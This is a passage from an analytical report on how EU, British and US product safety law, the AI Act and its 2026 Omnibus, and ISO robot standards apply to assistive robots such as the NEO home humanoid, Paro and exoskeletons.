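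Makers may have to classify their robots without official guidance. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an update by a compliance software company, reports that a new Commission guide is due before the end of 2026 but was unfinished on 11 November. The guide will not bind courts. By that date, the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, had approved four chapters, on cyberattacks and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. Editors were still working on the text about autonomous mobile machines.

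### What the maker must do on each answer

| | If NEO is a machine | If NEO is a household appliance with Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Main law on physical safety | Machinery Regulation | Radio Equipment Directive |
| Content of the duty | A long annex of requirements on moving parts, controls, stability, instructions and much else | A general duty to protect health and safety, including the low-voltage objectives |
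| Planned software updates | The risk assessment must address them | No equally specific duty |
| Outside check of physical safety | Only if the machine is on a high-risk list | Not required |
| Mark on the product | CE | CE |

Under either classification, 1X must do the usual paperwork for a CE mark, and NEO must meet the radio directive's rules on interference. The largest difference is in how precisely the law sets out what the designer should consider. The radio directive's safety clause is a single sentence, while the Machinery Regulation is more detailed. Under Recital 11, for instance, makers should allow for consumers knowing less about machinery than professionals do. This also applies to machinery that a business normally uses to provide a service to a consumer, which should help the care home resident in a robotic lift.

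Classifying NEO as a machine would not necessarily mean that an outside body assesses it. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, the regulation limits third-party assessment to "high risk machinery products", which Annex I lists in two parts. A notified body must always assess products in Part A. Makers of Part B products can assess them themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. Makers of all other machines assess their own products. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision on harmonised standards under the new regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026).

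Neither part of Annex I names humanoids, although Part A includes machines whose safety functions depend on certain kinds of machine learning. The Commission can add a category without a new law. A category can go into Part A only if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Home humanoids arguably meet both of these conditions. If a member state raises concerns about a missing category, the Commission must assess it immediately.

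Listing home humanoids in Annex I would be a fairly quick way to get an independent check on them. However, the Commission has to consider past accidents, and few people have had a humanoid at home long enough for an accident to happen. A more serious problem is that Annex I only categorises products the regulation already covers. If a home humanoid counts as a household appliance, the regulation doesn't cover it, so the listing would have no effect on humanoids in people's houses.

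Care homes are in a different position because the exclusion covers only appliances for domestic use. Under the Commission's guide, appliances that makers intend for commercial use stay under machinery law, even if they do the same housekeeping. So if 1X sold a care home edition of NEO with identical hardware, that edition would be a machine. This is the wrong way round, because the more detailed law would cover the robot in a care home, where staff can learn to operate it and switch it off, but might not cover the same robot in the home of someone living alone.

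### The General Product Safety Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or GPSR, applies to consumer products and risks that no more specific law covers. Article 5 allows companies to sell only safe products, meaning those that present no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with their use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The MDR's test depends instead on what the maker intends. An 84-year-old grabbing a humanoid's arm while getting up from the sofa is reasonably foreseeable, so it matters under the GPSR even if the manual forbids it.

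The law covers some robots that consumers never buy. It applies to products that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker meant them for professionals, and to products that a business supplies as part of a service. Recital 17 of the European Union's regulation includes products to which consumers are "directly exposed" during a service. This seems to include a robot that a nurse uses to lift a care home resident, although the law does not cover the service itself, including how well the nurse does the lifting.

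Article 6 lists what makers and authorities must take into account when they judge whether a product is safe. Several items could have been written for assistive robots:

- the risk to vulnerable consumers "such as children, older people and persons with disabilities"
- the effect of other products that people will foreseeably connect to it, and of separate items, such as an app, that change how it works
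- cybersecurity features, where an attack or a lost connection could make the product unsafe
- its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", where the nature of the product requires this
- an appearance that invites misuse, for example because an adult's product looks like something for children

The last item is relevant to Paro and other furry companion robots. Recital 23 goes further and includes risks to mental health from digitally connected products, especially for vulnerable people. This is about as close as EU product safety law comes to addressing the distress of the resident whose robot is sent away for repair. But recitals only help to interpret a law and create no duties, and this one mainly concerns children.

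The list gives makers subjects to consider but doesn't specify the result they must reach. Where no suitable European standard exists, Article 8 points to international standards, the state of the art and reasonable consumer expectations, among other things. Makers also don't have to match the safest robot on sale, because the existence of a less risky product is not a ground for calling another dangerous.

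A bigger problem is that the GPSR may not apply to the risks for which it would be most useful. Its safety duty covers only risks that more specific EU laws do not, and almost every powered robot falls under at least one such law, even if only the one on radio equipment or electromagnetic interference. Since radio equipment must protect "health and safety" in general, the maker of a connected household robot could argue that the radio directive already covers every physical risk. That general requirement would then displace the GPSR's provisions on older people and learning functions. An authority could reply that so general a requirement does not really cover the risk of a humanoid falling on someone, and the text supports either view.

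Article 9 of the GPSR requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before sale, describe the product in a technical file and keep the file for ten years. But Article 2 exempts manufacturers from all of these duties for products that have their own harmonised law. The manufacturer of a connected companion robot must still make sure it is safe in respects that the radio directive does not cover, possibly including mental health, but the GPSR does not require a written analysis showing this. An inspector who asks for one may find only a file about radio waves and electrical safety.

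### The United States acts mostly after sale

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household robots that are not medical devices. The CPSC does not approve products before sale, and American law has no equivalent of the EU's general duty to sell only safe consumer products. The agency can write a mandatory standard for a type of product, and makers must then certify that their products meet it. But it must rely on a voluntary industry standard instead if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it.

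No mandatory federal standard covers household humanoids, so 1X can deliver NEO to American homes without a federal safety certificate for the robot as a whole. Most of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power applies after a product reaches the market. Companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can then seek a recall or go to court to stop sales.

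In practice, the two systems differ less than this suggests. Whether NEO counts as a machine or an appliance in Europe, its maker will probably assess most of its physical safety itself. The difference is that Europe requires this assessment before the first sale and lets authorities demand to see it even if nobody has been hurt. How much this protects people depends on how often authorities ask to see the assessment.

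In the United States, the CPSC has no authority over medical devices, so the Food and Drug Administration regulates Paro and the ReWalk exoskeleton. The CPSC is more likely to regulate a powered leg frame for hikers, so a change in marketing can move similar hardware from one agency to the other.

### Does anyone oversee a robot in a private home?

In *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, Winfield and Studley (2023) of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argue that British regulation of personal care robots depends on where people use them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplaces, including hospitals and care homes, so robots used there "arguably" fall within its remit. The same robots "are not subject to any regulatory oversight" when people use them in private homes.

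British product regulations on machinery, electrical equipment and general safety apply when a company sells a robot, and they still apply after the buyer takes it home. If the robot's arm is found to crush fingers, trading standards officers or the national product safety office can order a recall, even though most of the recalled robots will be in private houses. EU law works the same way.

The rules that apply to an assistive robot depend partly on whether it is used at work or at home. British employers must keep work equipment in good repair and train the people who operate it, and HSE inspectors can check that they do. EU countries have similar rules under a 2009 directive on work equipment. In a British care home, for example, a competent person must thoroughly examine a hoist that lifts residents, normally every six months. If a family buys the same hoist and uses it themselves, no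 such rule applies, and they may discover a worn strap only when it breaks. The same would be true of a lifting robot, which also has software and batteries that can fail.

Home care falls between workplace and household use. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect their staff and other people their business affects. If a home-care company such as Cera puts a robot in a client's living room, the company probably owes the client that duty even though the house is private. But a family does not take on the duty merely by hiring a carer to work in the household. Whether the duty applies may therefore depend more on who brought the robot into the house than on where the robot is used.

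Winfield and Studley also point out that no agency has the job of investigating robot accidents at home. They draw a comparison with drones. Since November 2019, people in the UK have had to register and pass a theory test before they fly one, even for fun. Governments can evidently regulate how private individuals use a robot when they think the danger justifies it. A theory test would not suit a robot whose main user has dementia, and a periodic inspection, like the one for hoists, would make more sense.

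EU countries have some room to require regular checks on home robots. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect "persons, including workers" who use machinery, so long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. Nothing in that wording limits such rules to factories or care homes. The radio directive is stricter. Its Article 7 lets countries add requirements for using radio equipment only for reasons related to the radio spectrum, interference or public health. If a home humanoid is classed as an appliance, a government that wanted its grip checked every year would have to justify the check as a public health measure.

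## Rules for robots that learn and act on their own

The main novelty of the Machinery Regulation is its requirements for machines that act without an operator or change through learning. These requirements apply to a robot's maker only if the robot counts as machinery, so none would apply to a home humanoid that qualifies as a household appliance. The regulation refers to autonomy and to "self-evolving behaviour" (behaviour that changes through learning) and, as Mahler points out, does not use the term "AI".

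### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The detailed duties are in Annex III of the European Union's regulation. These are the main ones for a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy:

- Its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.
- It must record data on how its safety software makes decisions.
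- The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that will foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and explain to its operator what it is about to do and why.

Further rules apply to autonomous mobile machinery, which moves around and performs its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Of the four test robots, only NEO, the home humanoid, clearly fits this description. The feeding arm stays on the table, and the exoskeleton moves with its wearer.

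Depending on the maker's risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both. Mahler gives the example of a hospital, where a transport robot could stay in the pharmacy wing while a robot in the public corridors would need to detect people. In a flat, nobody can fence a humanoid off from the person it serves, so the maker has to rely on detection. Detection protects people less there than in a corridor, where a robot is safe if it stops before it reaches anyone, because a robot that steadies someone on the way to the bathroom has to touch them.

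"Where relevant", these machines also need a supervisory function, which is a remote device that alerts a person to danger and lets them stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Supervisors may take these actions only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine must not operate when the function is inactive. In a factory, the supervisor might sit in a control room, but a home robot's owner may be asleep or have dementia, so a relative with an app or the maker's staff would have to supervise. Mahler observes that the regulation leaves open when supervision is necessary and who should provide it. The regulation also requires the function to be active but doesn't require anyone to pay attention to it, so an app that sends alerts to a phone nobody is checking might well comply.

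A 1X employee who steers NEO through a chore does more than the regulation allows a supervisor to do. The regulation treats someone who guides a machine by remote control as its driver. The robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time.

The regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on safety decisions for one year. Machines in general must also log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after sale, and keep that log for five years. Both records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, so the regulation gives an injured person no right to see them.

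Mahler also finds the regulation's idea of an "operator" awkward for robots that work alone. The machine must explain its plans to operators, while other people are entitled only to an appropriate response. When a nurse uses a robot to lift a care home resident, the explanation goes to the nurse, not to the resident. Mahler suggests the rules may need more roles, such as patient and family member.

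### Fitting a task space to spoken requests

The limit on tasks exists because the maker assesses the risks before sale. As Mahler explains, a robot that teaches itself something new could go beyond what that assessment covered. If a robot learns better ways to stack boxes inside a cage, its maker can define the limit as those boxes and that cage.

NEO's owner, by contrast, can ask for almost anything. Mahler notes that users typically choose a robot's tasks and work area, that they often change these choices, and that a software update or a new hand may expand what the robot can do. The limits therefore have to be adaptable, and Mahler leaves the method to future standards.

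A maker could write a closed list of tasks, such as folding towels and loading the dishwasher. This would be the easiest option to test, but it would limit a general-purpose robot to fixed functions, like an appliance. The software would also have to decide whether a request like "could you sort out the kitchen?" is on the list, and it might decide wrongly. Approved tasks can also be unsafe in combination. Boiling a kettle and bringing a drink to someone in bed may each be acceptable, but carrying the boiling kettle to the bed is not. With 50 approved tasks, there are 2,450 ways to do two different ones in a row and 117,600 ways to do three.

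If the maker defines the task as "household chores in the owner's home", nearly every request falls within it, so the requirement rules out almost nothing.

A more promising approach is to leave the list of chores open and limit the physical conditions, such as how fast the arms move, how hard they push, which rooms the robot enters and whether it may carry knives or hot liquids. An assessor can test these limits without predicting every sentence an owner might say. But they do not prevent errors of meaning, such as handing over the wrong tablets, which a robot can do while staying within every physical limit. The maker would probably also need a short closed list of permitted tasks for anything that involves the owner's body or medicines. The regulation seems to allow this combination, since it requires a defined space but does not prescribe who defines it or how.

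### When an outside body must check the learning parts

Part A of Annex I lists products that a notified body must assess. Its machine-learning entries cover systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. If such a system is built into a robot, the notified body must assess only that system, not the rest of the robot.

A safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk. Mahler's example is an emergency stop that uses machine learning. A neural network that works out how to fold a shirt performs no safety function, although its mistakes could hurt someone. NEO's maker could therefore let a neural network choose the robot's movements and use a conventional program to limit their speed and force. If only the conventional program performs safety functions, no notified body has to examine either of them.

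This incentive is partly good, because engineers can test a fixed limiter much more thoroughly than a neural network. But the limiter would not detect the wrong tablets either, and nobody outside the company would have checked the software that chose them.

It is also unclear what "self-evolving" means, because the regulation gives no technical definition, as the testing company Intertek (2025) notes. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that finish training beforehand, which Intertek says make up the vast majority of AI in use. The word "evolving" suggests the narrow reading, but the broad one fits better with the regulation's reasons for stricter treatment, which Mahler quotes as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A model that has finished training can have all of these problems.

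On the narrow reading, a company could avoid the rule without trying to. It could collect data from thousands of homes, retrain its model in a data centre and send the updated model to every robot. All the robots would then behave differently, even though none had learned anything by itself.

The Commission's forthcoming guide may help, but IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the Commission's editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Standards are also behind. According to the April minutes of the European Commission's machinery expert group, officials were reviewing around 670 standards and would restrict those that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A maker who follows a restricted standard would still have to prove by other means that the AI is safe.

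### How the AI Act classed robots in 2024

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, requires openness about others, and sets the most requirements for high-risk AI systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

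An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and emotion recognition, whatever device runs the software. Article 6(1) covers AI in products and sets two conditions:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

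As adopted, Section A of the AI Act's Annex I listed the laws on machinery, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. The Act's duties were to apply directly to AI in those products, in addition to the product laws. Section B listed laws on cars, aircraft and other transport, where the Act's requirements would apply only through later changes to those laws.

Few assistive robots would have met both conditions in Article 6(1). A rehabilitation exoskeleton that uses AI to keep its wearer from falling would have met them, because a notified body must assess the exoskeleton as a medical device. NEO would have met them only if it counted as a machine and a self-evolving system performed its safety functions.

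### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. This was six days before the duties for most Annex III uses were due to start. It made four changes that matter for robots:

- The duties for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
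- Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt unless Parliament or the Council objects. They must apply by 2 August 2028.
- AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is.
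- If a product needs an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, its AI does not become high-risk under Article 6(1).

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, but the final text moved only the machinery law. The AI Act will therefore apply directly to a rehabilitation exoskeleton, while AI rules for the same device sold to hikers will come through the Machinery Regulation.

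The Radio Equipment Directive, which would govern NEO as a household appliance, is still in Section A. Before the Omnibus, someone could have argued that NEO's AI was high-risk if its radio or cybersecurity needed assessment by a notified body, but that argument no longer works. A humanoid that counts as an appliance is therefore covered by neither the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning nor the AI Act's duties for high-risk products.

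If a company sells the first unit of an exoskeleton model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new AI duties until it significantly changes the design.

### The argument over double regulation

Industry complained that companies would have to satisfy two laws for one machine. In April 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told company heads that industrial AI was in a "regulatory straightjacket", Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. DigitalEurope, a trade association, welcomed the change for machinery but called the deal a missed opportunity for medical device makers, most of them small firms, which still face both laws.

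Ebers found that the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) overlap but define terms such as "putting into service" differently and have different tests for how far a maker must reduce risk. An exoskeleton could be medium-risk under the MDR and high-risk under the AI Act. Mahler found a similar mismatch in record-keeping. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months.

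But some of these problems have simple solutions. A maker that keeps both sets of records for a year meets both minimum periods, although data protection law may limit how long it can keep personal data. The AI Act also already allowed companies to include its risk and quality checks in the procedures they follow under product law. The overlaps are a good reason to align the two laws, but a weaker reason to stop applying the AI Act directly to machinery.

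BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Bracy's publication that the deal rolls back consumer protections, creates "dangerous loopholes" and allows later Commission acts to weaken the safeguards further. Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, is more cautious, noting that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

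The delay is certain, although the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning and autonomy will still apply from January 2027. It is harder to judge whether protection will also become weaker. The Commission's mandate is fairly strict, since the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical duties and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

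Even so, the mandate covers only "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as equal treatment. The new requirements should cover a robot that drops small women more often because its training data included few of them, since that is a safety defect, but they may not cover a robot that often misunderstands people whose speech is slurred after a stroke. In 2024, Mahler was not very worried that the Machinery Regulation did not protect fundamental rights, because the AI Act would, but that is less reassuring now.

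The mandate also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which would have required a care home to assign trained, competent people to oversee a high-risk system. Existing training rules for work equipment cover part of this requirement.

### Do non-medical care robots escape the high-risk category?

Ebers, writing before the Omnibus, argues that assistive robots mostly fall outside the high-risk category, since AI in healthcare is high-risk only in medical devices that need third-party assessment. Ebers's examples include robots that care workers use for daily communication with older people.

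This is right about the medical route but leaves out machinery. A non-medical machine can have a learned safety function that needs a notified body, and the Commission's acts will impose duties on its AI. Medical status can even reduce scrutiny. Suppose a feeding arm uses a camera and machine learning to stop when the user turns away. As a class I medical device, the arm needs no outside assessment, so its AI is not high-risk. If the arm were an ordinary machine and its software counted as self-evolving, a notified body would have to check the stop function.

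A robot's AI can also be high-risk under Annex III, whose entry on biometrics includes AI for emotion recognition. The Act defines this as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The Omnibus did not change this entry, and its new limit for machinery covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so machines are not exempt. A companion robot that reads sadness in an older woman's face and adjusts its conversation will therefore probably be high-risk from December 2027, whether or not it is a medical device.

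Whether the entry covers a robot depends on how the robot works. A robot that only transcribes the woman's words and notices that she wrote or said "I'm lonely" is not using biometric data. The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a robot that looks for signs of pain falls outside the entry, although misreading pain could do more harm than misreading mood. Paro responds to touch and sound, which is not enough to bring it under the entry.

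A maker can also claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and profiling probably includes recording someone's moods over several weeks. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a maker cannot rely on a disclaimer if its marketing encourages a high-risk use.

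In care homes, the same camera may also capture staff. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so a robot that is allowed, under strict conditions, to infer a resident's emotions from their face is generally not allowed to do the same with a nurse.

Article 5(1)(b) protects vulnerable people more directly and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority need not prove that the company intended to distort the person's behaviour. The Omnibus added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to Article 5 but left this one unchanged.

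The ban would probably cover a companion robot that pleads with a man with dementia not to leave the room, if he starts missing meals as a result, but probably not one that talks him into a slightly more expensive subscription. The ban also does not require anyone to examine the robot before sale, though high-risk status can.

As amended, Article 2(2) applies only a few provisions of the Act to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in a machine. Article 5, which includes the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, is not among them. This hardly matters if a humanoid has separate systems for avoiding collisions and for conversation, but if a single neural network does both, its maker could argue that even this ban does not apply. A court would probably reject that argument, but lawmakers should have ruled it out.

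| Robot | Is its AI high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Exoskeleton for rehabilitation | Yes, if the AI is a safety component; the AI Act applies directly |
| Exoskeleton for leisure | Only if a self-evolving system performs safety functions; duties come through the Machinery Regulation |
| Feeding arm | Probably not, even though it is a medical device |
| Paro | Probably not |
| NEO as a machine | The same as the leisure exoskeleton, plus any emotion recognition |
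| NEO as a household appliance | Only if it recognises emotions |

Ebers's conclusion therefore holds for many robots. Those most likely to fall outside the rules do physical work, use conventional safety controls and do not read emotions. Some of them are medical devices, so whether a robot is medical does not determine whether it is covered.

### Frozen software and monthly updates

A robot's software may change after approval, whether or not the robot is high-risk. Ebers distinguishes static systems, which have finished learning, from dynamic ones, which continue to learn in use. Notified bodies in the EU do not certify dynamic medical devices. They require the maker to freeze the software at one point in its learning, and they assess that version.

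A conformity assessment shows only that a device meets the requirements when the assessor examines it. The MDR also requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. If an exoskeleton adjusts its balance control after every walk, the test results in its file soon stop matching how it behaves. Under current practice, the maker needs a new assessment whenever learning significantly changes the device's safety or performance. Ebers accepts that this may slow innovation but considers it justified because a faulty device can kill or disable someone.

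For an exoskeleton with monthly updates, the effect depends on what each update contains. Correcting a spelling mistake on the display is not an important change, but retraining the balance control probably is. If an assessment takes three months, the company cannot release each month's new balance control as soon as it is ready. It could instead follow one of the proposals Ebers discusses and keep training a separate copy in the laboratory, then submit a new version once the improvement is large enough. Users would then get fewer updates, each with an outside check, but they might wait longer for a change that prevents falls.

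Another proposal is to agree on the changes in advance. The maker would specify what may change, within what limits and with what tests, and would need a new assessment only if the system went beyond those limits. US law has allowed such plans for medical devices since 2022, and the AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Ebers warns that small permitted changes can add up to a device quite unlike the one the assessor approved, and recommends regular audits. For an exoskeleton, an auditor could repeat the original balance tests once a year to measure the combined effect of the updates.

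Machinery law is much looser. The Machinery Regulation treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new guards or other protective measures. An update that 1X has planned is therefore not a substantial modification. The original risk assessment should have covered the update, but a notified body needs to check this only if a learned system performs safety functions. 1X could sell NEO for laundry in January and send out an update in June that teaches it to help people out of the bath, without an outsider examining the new skill first.

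## Safe physical contact and the standards that define it

EU product law requires a robot to be safe when it touches someone, but it leaves the numerical limits to technical standards. Those standards are based mostly on factory practice, where machines are usually made safe by keeping people away from moving parts. Assistive robots, however, need close contact to do their job. The exoskeleton grips its wearer's legs throughout use, and the feeding arm has to reach the mouth. The standards offer much less guidance on this intended contact than on accidental collisions.

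### How helpful contact injures people

Crushing is the most familiar hazard. A robot arm that bumps into a man in the middle of a room pushes him back, and the force soon drops. If his back is against a wall or a bed rail, he can't move away, and the force rises until the motor stops. Bedrooms and bathrooms, where much physical care happens, have many hard surfaces close to the person.

Moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair adds the risk of a fall. Halfway through, the person may grab the rail, stiffen with fright or start to slide. An emergency stop, which makes most factory robots safe, may leave the person suspended until somebody finds a way to lower them.

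An exoskeleton pulls on its wearer's skin and joints at every step, though it rarely hits them. The knee's axis shifts as the leg bends, so a frame with a fixed hinge drifts slightly out of line. Its cuffs then drag on the skin, and its motors load the joint at an angle. The rubbing might give a healthy hiker a blister, but it can open a wound in an 80-year-old with thin skin, and someone who has lost feeling in a leg after a stroke may not notice it. The motors can also push a stiff knee past its range of motion or break a weakened bone.

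The feeding arm can cause choking with hardly any force. Many people who cannot feed themselves also have trouble swallowing, and they can choke if the arm offers the next spoonful too soon or keeps feeding them after they have slumped to one side.

A two-legged humanoid such as NEO stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. Cutting the power is one of the oldest safety measures in machinery, but it makes this kind of robot collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

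### ISO 13482 and its three types of robot

The main standard for non-medical robots that touch people comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers three types in particular:

- mobile servant robots, which move around and fetch or handle things
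- physical assistant robots, which help people with physical tasks such as standing up or walking, and which include exoskeletons
- person carrier robots, which transport people

The standard covers each hazard separately. The maker first tries to remove a hazard by design, for example with a weaker motor, then adds protective measures such as a sensor that stops the arm, and relies on warnings only for the risk that remains. The maker must then verify the result, using methods such as inspection, measurement, practical tests, observation of the robot at work, and checks of its circuit diagrams and software. A separate technical report from 2020, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests in more detail, but it is only guidance.

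According to ISO's summary of the standard, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on impact hazards, such as limits for pain or injury, in 2014. A company could therefore measure exactly how hard its robot hits a dummy and still not know whether the result was acceptable.

ISO 13482 also excludes medical devices and toys. In the EU, this rules out the feeding arm, the rehabilitation exoskeleton, and Paro as long as its maker sells it as a toy. Only the leisure exoskeleton and NEO remain in scope. The makers of the excluded products may still borrow ideas from the standard.

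### What the revision changes

The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has been a final draft since July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already uses the name EN ISO 13482:2026 on its webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but ISO does not appear to have published the new edition yet.

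*Robotics*, a notice from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives two reasons for the revision. Few service robots were in real use in 2014, so the first edition paid too little attention to the differences between types. It also did not fully account for the limits of the parts that manufacturers could buy. The second reason makes some sense, since a requirement is useless if no available sensor can meet it. But a standard based too closely on available parts may end up permitting whatever level of safety those parts provide.

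National standards bodies voted in late 2024 on an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The draft widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots, which include machines for commercial work, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and robots that use lifts.

Exoskeletons gain the most from the draft, which has a clause just for wearable robots. The clause's eleven headings match the real hazards well, including loss of power, putting the robot on and taking it off, and assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range. Only four of the eleven have their own verification section, and loss of power isn't one of them, although a general verification clause applies to the whole standard.

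The draft revision of ISO 13482 would leave people carried by robots with less protection. It removes the clauses on person carriers, and its scope states that it provides no requirements for transporting people with service robots. The foreword gives no reason. Unless the final text restores those clauses, the new edition will not cover a robot that drives a resident down the corridor. It is unclear whether moving someone from a bed to a chair counts as transport. If it does, the revised standard will have no specific requirements for one of the most dangerous things a care robot can do.

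The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits. If 1X tells customers not to lean on NEO, the definition excludes an older man holding its arm to stand up. If NEO counts as a machine, EU machinery law would still require 1X to consider this as reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the definition encourages manufacturers to design for the contact they intend, even though people who are about to fall grab whatever is nearest.

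The draft doesn't fill the gap in the figures either. Its clause on force control takes up less than one of its more than 120 pages. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, reports that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods that would deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. Two of the standards the draft relies on cover how fast people approach machinery and how large their bodies are. A footnote to them requires makers to consider whether the data suit the robot's users, especially older people and children. The instruction is sensible, but a maker who concludes that the data don't suit an 85-year-old still has to find better data.

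Market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcement, so Lee's other criticism, that the standard has no enforcement mechanism, is misplaced. But inspectors need a measurable requirement to enforce.

### One exoskeleton under two standards

The exoskeleton company described earlier would choose a standard according to how it markets the same device. If it advertises easier stairs, the natural standard is ISO 13482. If it advertises retraining walking after a stroke, it would turn to IEC 80601-2-78, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2019. That standard covers medical robots that physically interact with patients to rehabilitate, assess, compensate for or alleviate an impairment of movement. It adds to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment.

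| | Sold for easier walking | Sold for rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | ISO 13482 | IEC 80601-2-78 with IEC 60601-1 |
| Expected user | Anyone, whatever their age or ability | A patient with impaired movement |
| Aim | Reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level | The same, and also maintain "essential performance" |
| Parts that touch the body | Requirements on forces, skin and joints | The same concerns, plus strict limits on electric current that leaks into the patient |
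| Dedicated walking tests | None in the 2014 edition | ISO 5363 |

Essential performance means the clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. Because the battery could fail halfway up a flight of stairs, the maker of the rehabilitation model has to decide whether holding the patient up is essential performance. If it is, the maker must show that the frame still does it when a single part fails. The maker of the leisure model must also deal with power loss, but can rely more on the assumption that the wearer has working legs. That assumption is reasonable for hikers but not for the older customers the word "easier" will attract.

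The last row of the table, ISO 5363, is a test method for medical lower-limb exoskeletons. Moon In-hyeok, a Korean professor, proposed it, and it was published in April 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Take a Leading Role in Standardization*. Makers of leisure exoskeletons can also run the tests, and careful ones probably would.

The medical route is not stricter in every way, since the draft revision of ISO 13482 covers the mechanical hazards of wearing a robot in great detail, including vibration and movements out of step with the wearer's. An exoskeleton that met both standards would be safer than one that met only one. The draft partly allows for this, because it applies to robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope.

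Researchers from two EU-funded projects, SAFEandSOUND and EUROBENCH, studied how well the 2014 standard deals with exoskeletons used in everyday life. They found that it does not address safety "sufficiently and comprehensively", according to *Laying down the rules for safer wearable robots*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. They wanted improvements to the standard's scope, hazard definitions, and treatment of gender and psychological factors. They also argued that it covers so many kinds of robot that makers are confused about how much protection each one needs, and they suggested a separate standard for each category.

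The point about gender concerns physical safety, whatever one's view of the ethics, because a frame with its hinge in the wrong place on a short woman's leg loads her knee at an angle. Another question in the summary is whether high prices will put exoskeletons out of most people's reach, but a safety standard can do little about that. The revision goes partway towards separate standards by giving wearable robots their own clause. Fully separate standards would help with exoskeletons, which do one thing, but would work badly for a humanoid that fetches a cup, holds a conversation and then helps its owner up.

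### The speed at which a robot may hit someone

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 ISO moved the specification's method into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot applications. The 2024 draft standard for service robots did not list either document as a required reference, so a maker who uses the method for a home robot is borrowing it from industrial standards.

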